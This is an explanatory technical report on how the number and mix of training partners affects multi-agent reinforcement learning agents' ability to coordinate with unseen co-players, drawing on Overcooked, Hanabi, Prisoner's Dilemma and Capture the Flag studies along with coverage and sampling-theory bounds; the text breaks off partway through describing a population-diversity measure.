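# Training population size and generalisation to unseen co-players in multi-agent reinforcement learning

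## Self-play, training populations and tests with unseen partners

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. What each agent learns depends on which other players it trains with. An agent that trains only with copies of itself often plays badly with anyone else, and the usual remedy is to train it with a larger set of different players.

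The failure is easy to see in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked that Carroll, Shah and colleagues built to study coordination (*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, 2019). Two cooks share a small grid kitchen, where they fill a pot with three onions, wait 20 time steps, plate the soup and deliver it. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. One of the five standard kitchens, Coordination Ring, has a single circle of free squares. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) explains that the cooks must therefore agree on a direction of travel or they block each other. Carroll and colleagues noticed that agents trained only with copies of themselves usually went one way round for a given part of the job. People had no such habit, and the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way.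 Two of these agents from separate training runs can get stuck for longer, since neither has learned to give way. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues trained ten agents separately in this kitchen (*OvercookedV2*, 2025). The agents scored 214 on average when paired with their own copies, but only 96 when paired with each other.

### Policies, games and payoffs

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations. In this field, the policy is nearly always a neural network that gives each available action a probability. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The algorithm searches for a policy with a high return, which is the total reward over an episode of play, although many algorithms give later rewards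 slightly less weight.

The version with several players is called a Markov game. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, define one by its possible states, what each player observes in each state, the actions open to each player, and the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions. Because these probabilities depend on everyone's actions, the other players are part of the environment from one agent's point of view, and a new player changes what happens next even if every wall and pot stays in place. The agent under test is called the focal agent. Any other player is a co-player, or a partner when the players share a goal.

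In a common-payoff game such as Overcooked, all players receive the same reward. In a competitive game such as Capture the Flag, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests only partly conflict. McKee and colleagues use a mixed-motive game called HarvestPatch, in which six players pick apples that regrow only where other apples remain nearby. Each player does best by picking fast, but the group does best if everyone limits their picking.

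Self-play, in which all players are copies of one policy, has a good record in competitive games such as Go, but it can fail when players share a payoff. Carroll and colleagues explain the difference with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent assumes the worst and takes a branch that guarantees it at least 3 points. The human opponent makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the common-payoff tree, the agent heads for a branch worth 8 points to both players, but the human partner makes a mistake and both get 1. An agent that has prepared for the worst opponent can only gain from an unexpected move, whereas a plan that needs both players can fail because of one. The guarantee against a worst-case opponent holds in two-player zero-sum games, but not in every game with some competition.

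### Why self-play overfits to its partner

Suppose two players each name one of four options at the same moment, and both score 1 if they name the same option and 0 otherwise. An agent starts out choosing the options with probabilities 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24. When it plays against a copy of itself, it scores 0.28 on average by naming the first option and 0.24 by naming any of the others. Training therefore makes it name the first option slightly more often, which raises that option's average score further, until the agent always names it and scores 1. The agent favoured the first option at the start only because of the random numbers that initialised its network. Another training run could start out favouring the third option and end up always naming that one, also scoring 1.

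Each of the four endpoints is a convention, one of several equally good ways to coordinate that works only if the partner follows it too. An agent from the first run scores 0 with an agent from the second. If all four endpoints are equally likely, the average score over many pairs of independently trained agents is 1/4, the same as two players would get by guessing. This failure isn't visible in the training scores, which are 1 in every run.

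Continued self-play does not undo a convention that a pair reached by accident. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that self-play in a competitive game keeps producing new experience, because each copy gains by exploiting the other. In a cooperative game, once the two copies have found something that works, neither gains by trying anything else alone. In their test game, two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid and earn reward when they stand on different green squares, one above and one below, so there are just two conventions. Self-play pairs settle on who goes up and who goes down, and then fail with agents from other runs. Agents that had trained with several partners did better, apparently by going wherever the partner did not.

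That last result depends on the agent being able to observe its partner. In a single round of the four-option game, it has no earlier choices to observe, and even an agent trained against followers of all four conventions cannot average more than 1/4. Over ten rounds, it can copy its partner's previous choice. If the partner never changes its choice, the agent scores 1/4 on average in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, or 0.925 per round. A self-play agent has no reason to learn this copying rule, because its partner always makes the same choice as it does.

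Clashing conventions are only one reason self-play agents do badly with new partners. Another is that an agent's own habits determine which situations it sees in training. *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* argues that a self-play policy typically performs well only in those situations, and that a new partner is likely to lead it out of them. Gessler and colleagues tried to separate the two causes. Several times during training, they paired up their ten agents, recorded positions from the games, and started later training episodes from those positions. Each agent still practised only with its own copy, so no two agents could settle on a joint convention.

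| Kitchen | Score with own copy | Score with the other agents | Gap | Gap after training from recorded positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 44 |

Much of the gap in Overcooked therefore comes from unfamiliar positions. The recorded positions came from games among the same agents that were later tested together, so the experiment is better evidence about the cause than for a practical cure. Training from these positions also left more than half of the gap in Coordination Ring, where the direction of travel is a real convention. In a new kitchen that the same researchers designed so that only one cook can see the recipe, the agents scored 154 with their copies and −55 with each other (mistakes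 cost points). Training from recorded positions raised the second score only to −17. The cooks had made up private signals, such as leaving a particular ingredient on a counter, and practice in unfamiliar positions doesn't teach a new partner what those signals mean.

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a third cause, which appears when effort reduces the reward of the agent that makes it. One agent can learn to leave the work to the other, and the team then does well in training but badly when the idle agent is paired with a partner that works less.

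### Two ways to build a training population

The focal agent's training population is the set of distinct policies it meets in training, and the population size, N, is the number of policies in that set. In self-play, N = 1. N does not depend on the number of players in a game. All the players in an eight-player game can be copies of one policy, and training on a two-player game can draw on a hundred policies.

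In population play, the focal agent's co-players come from such a population. In the simplest arrangement, all the members learn together. McKee and colleagues draw players at random from the population for each episode, and every player drawn learns from that episode. In common-payoff games, members that play together are rewarded for agreeing, so they drift towards the same conventions, and a population with N = 32 may contain little more variety than one policy. Carroll and colleagues regularly replaced the worst members with altered copies of the best, and their agents coordinated poorly with people in much the same ways as self-play agents did.

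The alternative is to keep the partners apart until they have finished learning. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduces a two-stage version called Fictitious Co-Play.

In the first stage they train 32 agents in self-play, each from a different random start, and never let them meet. Separate runs can break ties differently, so the pool may contain both clockwise and anticlockwise cooks. They also save three snapshots, or checkpoints, of every agent: one before any training, one when the agent reaches half its final reward, and one at the end. The early checkpoints stand in for unskilled partners and cost nothing extra to produce. (In a later comparison, they turned out to matter a good deal.)

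In the second stage the researchers freeze all the checkpoints and train one new agent with partners drawn from them at random. The partners no longer learn, so all the adapting falls to the new agent. Write S(π, π′) for the expected return when policy π plays with policy π′. Each first-stage agent looks for a policy that maximises S(π, π), its score with itself. The second-stage agent maximises its average score over the M frozen policies:

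J(π) = [ S(π, π₁) + S(π, π₂) + … + S(π, π_M) ] / M

A policy that reaches the maximum is a best response to that mixture of partners. Strouse and colleagues give their population size as 32, which is the number of training runs. They use three checkpoints from each run, so the new agent is paired with 96 distinct policies. Values of N from different papers may therefore not be directly comparable.

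The formula rewards a good average, so a rare kind of partner has little effect on the score. If 29 of 32 equally skilled partners go clockwise and three go anticlockwise, an agent that fails completely with those three loses only about a tenth of the available score. The first stage also does not guarantee that the pool will include rare kinds. Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, object that Fictitious Co-Play relies on a varied pool but cannot measure or enforce that variety, and Strouse and colleagues expected that more complex games might need unrealistically many partners. Even so, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, still build their partner pool this way, from different random starts and early, middle and late checkpoints.

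### Testing with partners the agent has never met

A fair test needs held-out partners, meaning agents that the focal agent never met in training. The easiest way to get them is to run the same training method several times from different random starts and pair the resulting agents. This is the narrow and most common form of cross-play. Lucas and Allen define a method's self-play score as the average of V(π, π) over the policies it produces, where V is the team's expected return, and its cross-play score as the average of V(π, π′) over pairs of independently produced policies. A low cross-play score suggests that a method generalises poorly, since agents that cannot work with partners trained by the same method are unlikely to work with other unseen partners.

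A high score is harder to interpret, because a method can earn it by always arriving at the same convention. Off-Belief Learning, an algorithm designed to end in a unique policy, scored 23.8 out of 25 this way in the cooperative card game Hanabi, but Lucas and Allen found that it could do poorly with agents from other methods. They recommend testing with a pool of agents from different algorithms. The result then depends on which agents are in the pool, so scores from two pools are not comparable, and a pool full of agents designed for coordination favours others of that type.

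Scripted partners follow hand-written rules. Researchers know what such a partner will do, so failures are easy to diagnose, but the rules may not resemble the behaviour of any partner the agent would meet. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used both scripted partners and a bank of ten held-out partners in Cramped Room. An agent trained jointly with one partner by a standard algorithm scored 18.49 with that partner and 2.99 with the bank, and the cooks collided or blocked each other in 28 per cent of steps. Training had left the agent with fixed habits, and it scored 9.81 points lower with the bank than it had before training, and 51.98 points lower with competent scripted partners.

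Gessler and colleagues found a gap of 2 points in the same kitchen. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the size of a generalisation gap depends heavily on how good the agents are and whom they play with. The agents that scored 259 were highly skilled, whereas a score of 18.49 is less than the usual 20 points for one soup. The partners also differed.

Many of these projects ultimately aim to build agents that work with people, but testing with people is slow and expensive. A common substitute is a human proxy, a network trained to imitate recorded human play. Carroll and colleagues had about 16 recorded games per kitchen to train theirs. The proxies sometimes got stuck repeating one action and needed a hand-written rule to free them. They also did not adapt, whereas the people in the same project learned to step out of the way of an agent that would not give way.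 This probably explains why self-play agents looked less bad with people than with proxies. Human studies can therefore overrate an agent, because its score may partly reflect adjustments that the person made.

Strouse and colleagues combined several of these tests before testing with people. They paired each method's agents with a human proxy, a set of self-play agents of varied skill and design, and untrained agents that act at random. Fictitious Co-Play beat the other methods with all three kinds of partner. As they concede, its lead with the untrained agents deserves the least weight because its training pool already contained partners of that type.

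Nearly everyone reports an average score over partners, which hides failures. In Counter Circuit, Gessler and colleagues found that some pairs of agents that had not trained together matched the self-play score of about 163 while others delivered nothing, and the average was 59. The worst-case score, which is the agent's score with the held-out partner it does worst with, reveals such failures. However, a single partner with whom no policy could do well can determine the result for every agent in the comparison, and adding test partners can only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

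### Overfitting to co-players and the question of N

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) made the first systematic measurement of this problem in deep reinforcement learning, in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two policies together, repeated this several times, then paired policies from different runs and measured how much reward was lost. In laser tag, where players hunt each other with light beams, the loss was 34 per cent on the smallest map and 72 per cent on the map where players saw least of what was going on. In a game of gathering apples without tagging, it was 0.3 per cent. In a third game, the players shared all rewards and scored only when both had reached their destinations. The loss there was just 2 per cent, so a shared payoff alone does not make an agent sensitive to its partner. The researchers explain that these last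 two games required hardly any coordination.

Their remedy was an early form of population training. They trained policies in levels, starting with random play, and each higher level learned against a mixture drawn from the levels up to its own. On the hardest laser tag map, three levels reduced the loss from 72 to 25 per cent, five levels to 16 and ten levels to 15. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the first few policies, although adding levels changes more than the number of policies.

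Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, gave the cooperative side of the problem its present name, zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with an unseen partner without further training. (The older field of ad hoc teamwork, which usually lets an agent learn about its teammates as they play, goes back at least to 2010.) They introduced the problem with a ten-lever game, of which the four-option game is a smaller copy. In Hanabi, they found that a leading self-play method scored 23.97 out of 25 with itself but 2.52 in cross-play. Their own method trains an agent with partners whose labels for the card colours have been shuffled, so that no convention can depend on a particular colour. It raised the cross-play score to 15.32, and to 22.07 with an additional training task. They also trained a population of agents, but this did not produce high cross-play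 scores in Hanabi.

Early results from adding partners are thus mixed. There was almost no room for improvement in apple gathering, a handful of policies helped a great deal in laser tag, and adding partners did not readily help in Hanabi. Qu and colleagues still criticise population methods as resource-intensive, dependent on hand-made design choices and lacking strong guarantees of better generalisation. Deciding whether to train with more partners therefore requires knowing when and why raising N improves play with unseen co-players.

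## Why more training partners should help, in theory

Each additional partner with different habits leads the focal agent into situations it would not reach in self-play, and the agent learns how to act in them.

Gessler and colleagues built a guessing game in which this is the only difficulty. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights one of two numbered bulbs, and the animal determines whether the number is odd or even. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. Both players gain 10 points for a right guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. They need no agreement, since an odd number means the same animal whichever button Alice presses. The researchers trained ten pairs in self-play and then swapped the partners. The new pairs failed because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that went with its own Alice's favourite buttons. A Bob that had trained with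 an Alice pressing buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten Alices. That random Alice was a single policy, so N was still 1. Bob benefited from training on a wider range of positions, and adding partners is only one way to widen that range.

A larger population is also likely to contain more conventions, such as both directions of travel in Coordination Ring, so the agent practises following each one.

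Training with several partners also reduces the reward for relying on one partner's habits. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point with a partner who always leaves the left-hand pot free and nothing with anyone else, while a more careful routine earns 0.8 with everybody. In self-play, the agent can learn both the habit and the shortcut, which then scores higher than the careful routine. With two equally frequent partners, only one of whom has the habit, the shortcut averages 0.5 and the careful routine is better. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) reports an early case in which agents that always trained with the same partners overfitted to them and could not cooperate with a new one. An ensemble method, which trains several policies for each player, did not solve the problem. The paper suggested training with a wider variety of partners.

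Finally, a mixed population gives the agent a reason to work out whom it is playing with. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied this in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, either player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against simple policies defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents got no label identifying their opponent. In a separate test, agents that had trained only against the simple policies identified an opponent's behaviour during the episode and switched to a best response, with no further change to their networks.

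Agents trained on the full mixture came to cooperate with each other. Agents that were told their opponent's identity at the start, and so had nothing to infer, ended up defecting, as did agents that trained only against one other learner. This is good evidence that training with varied partners can teach an agent to recognise its co-player, although it comes from one small game. The result does not show how many partners an agent needs, because the simple policies came from an effectively unlimited supply. *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested agents that had been trained with 15, 30 or 45 partners to adapt during play. Cooperation with unseen partners improved as the number of training partners rose. Total training time was the same for all three, so extra practice cannot explain the improvement.

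### A simple model of coverage

A toy model, devised for this report, shows how quickly the benefit of meeting more conventions should run out. Suppose a game has K equally common conventions. The agent trains with n partners, each following one convention chosen at random, and then meets a new partner chosen in the same way. The agent scores 1 if it met the new partner's convention in training, and otherwise scores s, which is between 0 and 1.

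Each training partner has a probability of 1 − 1/K of following some other convention than the new partner's. The probability that all n do so is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ, and in that case the agent loses 1 − s. Its expected score is therefore:

1 − (1 − s)(1 − 1/K)ⁿ

With four conventions, the model gives these scores:

| Training partners (n) | Score if a mismatch earns nothing (s = 0) | Score if a mismatch costs little (s = 0.9) |
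|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.925 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.944 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.968 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.990 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

Going from one partner to eight adds 0.65 in the first case and only 0.065 in the second. In both columns, each new partner closes a quarter of the remaining gap on average, but the gap is ten times as large when a mismatch earns nothing. The model therefore predicts diminishing returns in every game, and larger gains in games where the players strongly affect one another (the idea behind a measure called the level of influence).

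The number of partners needed depends on K. With s = 0, reaching an expected score of about 0.9 takes eight partners if there are four conventions and 45 if there are 20. Real conventions are also unlikely to be equally common. If one partner in a hundred follows a particular convention, a random population of 32 has a 72 per cent chance of not including any partner who follows it. Missing that convention barely affects the average score but can determine the worst-case score.

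Even when the conventions are equally common, the worst case improves more slowly than the average. When s = 0, the worst-case score is 0 until the agent has met all four conventions. Eight random partners cover all four only 62 per cent of the time, so more than a third of training runs would produce an agent that fails completely with some partners, even though the average score is 0.90. Raising the chance of full coverage above 90 per cent takes 13 partners.

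### When meeting every convention is not enough

The model assumes that an agent can tell when to use each convention it has practised. This fails if both players must choose at once without first observing anything about each other, as in a single round of the four-option game. The agent's best choice is then the most common convention. If 40 per cent of partners follow it, the agent averages 0.4 (with s = 0), whether it trained with ten partners or ten thousand. Training with more partners can only help the agent learn which convention is most common.

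The agent can do better if it has time to recognise its partner. If recognition takes the first r rounds of a T-round game and the agent gets no reward until then, it can average at most 1 − r/T of the maximum reward per round. The time spent on recognition therefore reduces average reward only slightly in a long game, but recognition may come too late to help in a short one.

An agent can also choose an action that works with many partners. In one version of Hu and colleagues' lever game, nine of the ten levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9, provided that both players pull the same one. Two strangers who each choose at random among the nine better levers match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. If both choose the tenth lever because it is the only one that stands out, they get 0.9. However, Hu and colleagues point out that algorithms which maximise the self-play score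 would never choose it. A population of ordinary self-play agents will therefore contain no partner that pulls the tenth lever, so a best response to that population will not pull it either, however large N is. An agent can learn to use a safe option that needs its partner's cooperation only if some partners in the training population use it.

Some safe options need much less from the partner. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, use a game called Cat & Dog, in which Alice sees the animal and Bob must guess it. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one costs 10. Alice can signal for free with a light, whose meaning is arbitrary, or pay 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Removing the wall thus leaves them with 5 points, as long as Bob then names the animal he can see. (Either player can also withdraw for a small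 reward.)

Suppose Alice trains with a group of Bobs who always guess, and a share p of them follow one reading of the light. A signal suited to them earns 20p − 10 on average, which beats the safe option's 5 only if p is above three quarters. With one partner, p is 1 and Alice learns to use the light. With three partners who picked their readings at random, the light is worth using only if all three agree, which happens a quarter of the time. With 15, at least 12 must agree, which happens 3.5 per cent of the time. Here a larger population makes Alice more likely to learn the safe option, and she doesn't need to recognise her partner to do so.

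Hayler and colleagues tested language models, which had not trained on the game with any population of partners. Pairs of different models scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro treated a lit bulb as the natural signal for a cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural signal for a dog. Two much smaller models usually removed the wall, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. General ability therefore does not reliably replace whatever a model would learn from training with a population of partners.

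Gessler and colleagues' redesigned kitchens give some evidence of what agents do learn from such a population. In the kitchen where self-play agents from different runs scored −55 together, a cook can give up some reward to reveal the recipe, and agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play scored 46. In two kitchens without that option, cooks could learn what each other's signals meant only from successful deliveries. Fictitious Co-Play raised the scores there from −81 to 6 and from −30 to 23, which are still very low. In two more kitchens, one cook had to infer the recipe from what the other put in the pot, and Fictitious Co-Play did worse than self-play, scoring 1 against 36 in one kitchen and 13 against 40 in the other. This pattern fits the argument about safe options, but the population-trained agents also scored poorly with their own copies in most of these kitchens, so some of them may have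 learned the task badly. Gessler and colleagues add that their population was relatively small and that a larger one might help.

### What sampling theory guarantees

Statistical learning theory treats the training partners as a sample from a wider distribution and describes how well the agent's average return over the sample predicts its average return over the distribution. Suppose all returns lie between 0 and 1, the N training partners are independent draws, and the agent chooses its policy from a finite set H.

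For one policy fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average return with the sample exceeds the true average by ε or more. That probability is at most e^(−2Nε²). The agent, however, picks its policy after seeing the training partners, and may pick one that happened to suit them. To allow for this, the argument adds up the probability of a misleading result over every policy in H, which gives at most |H|e^(−2Nε²), where |H| is the number of policies. Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the standard bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

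training average − average with new partners ≤ √[ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2N ]

*Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) states the same result as a minimum sample size. For a set of 2²⁰ policies (about a million) and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is 1.03 for N = 8, 0.51 for N = 32 and 0.09 for N = 1,000. Returns cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound for N = 8 is uninformative, and the bound for N = 32 still allows a score of 0.9 in training to fall to 0.39.

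A million policies is also very few, since a small network with 100,000 32-bit weights can represent up to 2 to the power of 3.2 million. For that many policies, the same formula requires about 111 million partners to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1. The bound therefore cannot justify a population of 8 or 32. Small populations may still work in practice, because the bound covers the worst case, in which training picks the policy whose performance on the sampled partners most overstates its performance on new ones, and actual gaps can be far smaller.

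The argument also depends on partners being drawn independently. Strouse and colleagues' 96 checkpoints are not 96 independent draws, because three come from each training run. Partners that learned together are even harder to treat as a random sample.

Above all, the guarantee requires that the test partners come from the same distribution as the training partners. *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (2021) attaches the same condition to its guarantee for groups of agents. Narrow cross-play roughly meets this condition if the training and test partners come from separate runs of one algorithm, but tests with people do not meet it if the training partners are artificial agents. *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* deliberately broke the condition by taking all the training partners from one part of the range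 of behaviour, and the agents adapted less well to partners from the rest of the range.

Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, derive a bound that does not require counting policies. Their algorithm, RILI, learns a compressed description of how its partner behaves and how that behaviour changes between interactions. It starts from a default probability distribution P₀ over such descriptions, and training replaces this with a learned distribution P. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖P₀), measures how far P has moved from P₀. It takes the place of ln|H| in what is known as a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). For costs between 0 and 1, where lower is better:

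cost with new partners ≤ cost in training + √[ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N ]

Parekh and Losey checked the bound in a simulated chase. One player hides on a circle and the agent tries to reach the hiding place without seeing it. Between interactions the hider moves round the circle by a fixed step, whose size and direction differ between partners. Parekh and Losey trained agents with 10, 20, 30 and 40 partners, three times each, and tested them without further learning on 1,000 partners from the same distribution. The actual cost stayed below the bound, and both fell as the number of training partners grew.

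This is better evidence for the direction of the theory's prediction than for its precision. Even if training had not moved P at all, the square root would be 0.49 for 10 partners and 0.26 for 40, with δ = 0.05, so the bound is loose and easy to satisfy. The game is also unusually favourable, because its partners differ in a single number and the agent has repeated interactions to infer it.

In another test, the researchers asked people online how they would evade the agent and turned the answers into four new rules for its partners, such as moving to the point opposite the agent's last position. RILI's performance dropped when it faced these partners. It recovered over the next 1,000 interactions, but only because it kept learning.

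### Choosing the mixture of partners

The bounds above concern the average over a mixture of partners that somebody has to choose. Most population methods give every partner equal weight, although there is rarely any reason to expect equal numbers of each kind later. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, instead choose the weights that are worst for the agent. Write U(π, σ) for the score of policy π with partner σ, and β(σ) for that partner's weight. They look for the policy that solves:

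max over π of [ min over β of Σ β(σ) U(π, σ) ]

For any policy, the average score is lowest when all the weight is on the partner with whom it scores worst. The solution therefore has the best worst-case score that any policy can achieve with the training population, and its average under any other weights is at least that high. In practice, the algorithm alternates between giving slightly more weight to partners with whom the agent scores badly and slightly improving the agent against the new mixture. A copy of the agent is also one of the possible partners.

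All the weight could go to a hopeless partner with whom every policy scores zero, and the agent would then learn nothing. A second version avoids this by using regret, which is the best score any policy could achieve with a partner minus the agent's actual score. A hopeless partner has zero regret, so it gets no weight. This version requires researchers to estimate a separate best response to each partner.

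Agents trained against nine hand-written policies in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma were tested with 512 random variants. The agent trained for the worst case scored 3.00 in its worst case, compared with 2.48 for an agent trained with equal weights. Its average was also slightly higher, at 8.34 against 8.07, but its largest regret was 9.00, compared with 5.63. Its training had concentrated on the opponent that always defects, and it never learned how to play against one that cooperates.

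The second test used two Overcooked-style kitchens, with ten training policies and ten separately trained test policies. The results below are averages over three training runs.

| Training method | Average with training partners | Average with new partners | Worst case with new partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case weights, using scores | 266.9 | 195.7 | 66.0 |
| Worst-case weights, using regret | 232.0 | 172.2 | 65.1 |
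| Equal weights | 209.7 | 151.4 | 33.6 |
| Self-play | 124.8 | 117.4 | 6.7 |

The first three methods used the same population, so N cannot explain the differences between them. Reweighting the partners nearly doubled the worst-case score, but the theory does not explain all of the results. Equal-weight training directly maximises the average in the first column, yet it came third on that measure, which means it had not finished learning. Villin and colleagues suggest that the shifting weights acted as a curriculum and sped up learning. Some of the gain with new partners may come from this faster learning and might shrink with longer training.

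Their guarantee for unseen partners again requires similarity to the training population. If every new partner's action probabilities differ from those of some training partner by a total of less than ε in every state, the worst-case score falls by less than εT²R/2, where T is the number of steps and R is the largest reward in one step. In the Prisoner's Dilemma test, where ε was 0.5, this allows the score to fall by 11.25 from a starting point of 3. In a 400-step game with rewards of up to 20, ε would have to be about 0.00001 to guarantee a loss of less than one soup. The guarantee is therefore more useful for describing what a population should cover than for predicting scores.

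### Cycles in competitive games

Competitive games give a different reason for training with a population, because an agent can keep beating its latest opponent without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it can learn paper to beat rock, scissors to beat paper, and then rock again to beat scissors. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that games people enjoy combine such cycles with real differences in skill. The worst strategies form few cycles because there are few ways to lose to everyone. Strategies of middling skill form many, and the number shrinks again towards the best play. If height represents skill and width the extent of the cycles, the game is shaped like a spinning top.

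The researchers prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their construction, each player uses its opening moves to signal which strategy it is following, while either player can still win. The two players then win or lose on purpose according to a prearranged table, which can contain any cycle. Nobody would play like this, but the proof shows that no population could cover all the mediocre ways to play Go.

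Czarnecki and colleagues first work out how large a population needs to be in an idealised game whose strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. Training repeatedly replaces one member of the population with a new strategy that beats all the current members. Once the population contains a whole layer, no strategy from that layer can beat them all, so the next one must come from a higher layer. A population as large as the layer is therefore enough to guarantee progress. If training starts below the widest layer, this guarantee requires a population as large as that layer.

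A population of this size is enough, but a smaller one sometimes works too. If rock, paper and scissors form one layer and the population contains only rock and paper, the next strategy must already come from a higher layer, because scissors loses to rock. A game with no cycles needs a population of only one, which is ordinary self-play. The argument also suggests why it helps if an agent begins by imitating experts or can search ahead. Such an agent starts nearer the narrow top and has fewer alternatives to cover.

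Real games do not divide so neatly, so the paper also defines looser groups, called Nash clusters. The first cluster contains the strategies in an equilibrium mixture, which is a mixture that no single strategy beats on average. Removing those strategies and repeating the process gives the later clusters. If a population contains a full cluster, any strategy that beats every member of the population must still belong to a better cluster.

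One experiment tested the prediction on tables of results between roughly 1,000 game-playing programs per game. It started with the k weakest programs and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest program that beat the population on average. Small populations went round in cycles. Larger ones got stronger before they stalled, and above a critical size nearly all reached the best program. The exceptions were in artificial games, including one built entirely from cycles, where no population size was enough. Because the experiment selected from existing programs instead of training new ones, it tests the games' geometry more directly than it tests reinforcement learning.

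Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, found the same shape in more than a billion human games. Cycles were most common at ratings of 1300 to 1700. The same selection procedure succeeded with populations of 50 or more, but that figure does not apply directly to training, because each "strategy" in their table was a band of player ratings, and narrower bands could well change the number.

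These results concern two-player competitive games, and they measure progress towards strong play rather than coordination with a stranger. They also predict a different curve from the coverage model, in which each added partner helps a little less than the last. In a game with cycles, a modest increase in N may leave training stuck at a slightly higher level, while a larger one stops it from getting stuck. A flat result between 8 and 16 opponents would therefore be weak evidence that 50 are unnecessary.

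## One experiment across four games: population sizes from 1 to 16

Neither the coverage model nor the theory of cycles predicts how large the gain from a bigger population will be in a particular game. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Environment and Population Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured it in four very different games, using the same learning algorithm in each. (Their 2022 journal article reports the same experiment.)

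### The four games

All four games take place on a grid, and each player sees only a window around its own position.

HarvestPatch is a mixed-motive game for six players. Apples grow in patches, and each apple is worth 1 point to the player who picks it. At each time step, a bare spot regrows its apple with a probability of 0.025 if at least three apples remain in the patch, 0.005 if two remain and 0.001 if one remains. An empty patch never recovers. Players can also fire a beam that removes another player for 50 steps.

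In Traffic Navigation, each of eight players earns 1 point for reaching a goal square and then gets a new goal. Scattered walls create narrow passages, and when two players collide, both lose 1 point, whoever caused it. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) used an earlier version with ten players and a penalty of 5 points per collision. Its 20 training runs produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right, and an agent trained in one convention earned less when placed with nine agents trained in the other.

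Overcooked is the two-player common-payoff game described earlier. Here, the agents make tomato soup in kitchens between four and nine squares on a side. To help them learn, the agents get 1 point for each tomato put in a pot, in addition to the usual reward for deliveries.

In Capture the Flag, two teams of two play against each other. A team scores by carrying the other team's flag back to its own base while its own flag is there. Three hits from a beam put a player out of the game for 20 steps. The agents learned from points for captures, tags and similar events, but the researchers judged them by which team won.

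### How the populations trained

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 1, 2, 4 and 8 agents in each game, and also populations of 16 in Capture the Flag. The agents in each population learned together. The random draw for an episode could pick the same agent more than once, so an agent sometimes met a copy of itself. In Overcooked, an agent's partner was its own copy in about half of the episodes with a population of 2 and in one eighth with a population of 8.

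Each population trained on one level, or map. The first run at every population size used the same level, the second run used another, and so on, so no population size had easier maps. Each condition had five runs, except that the Overcooked rewards come from 20. Every agent trained for the same number of steps regardless of population size, for example 3 billion in Overcooked, so members of large populations had no more practice than a self-play agent. In total, though, a population of eight used eight times as much training.

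The researchers tested agents from two populations together, both trained on the same level. They put one focal agent with five others in HarvestPatch, seven in Traffic Navigation and one in Overcooked. In Capture the Flag, a pair from one population played a pair from the other. The focal agent had trained on the map but not with the other players.

### Expected action variation

To find out whether larger populations really contained more varied behaviour, McKee and colleagues devised a measure called expected action variation. The calculation has four steps:

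1. Play some episodes with every population and collect a shared pool of game states.
2. Put each agent in each of these states many times and record how often it chooses each action.
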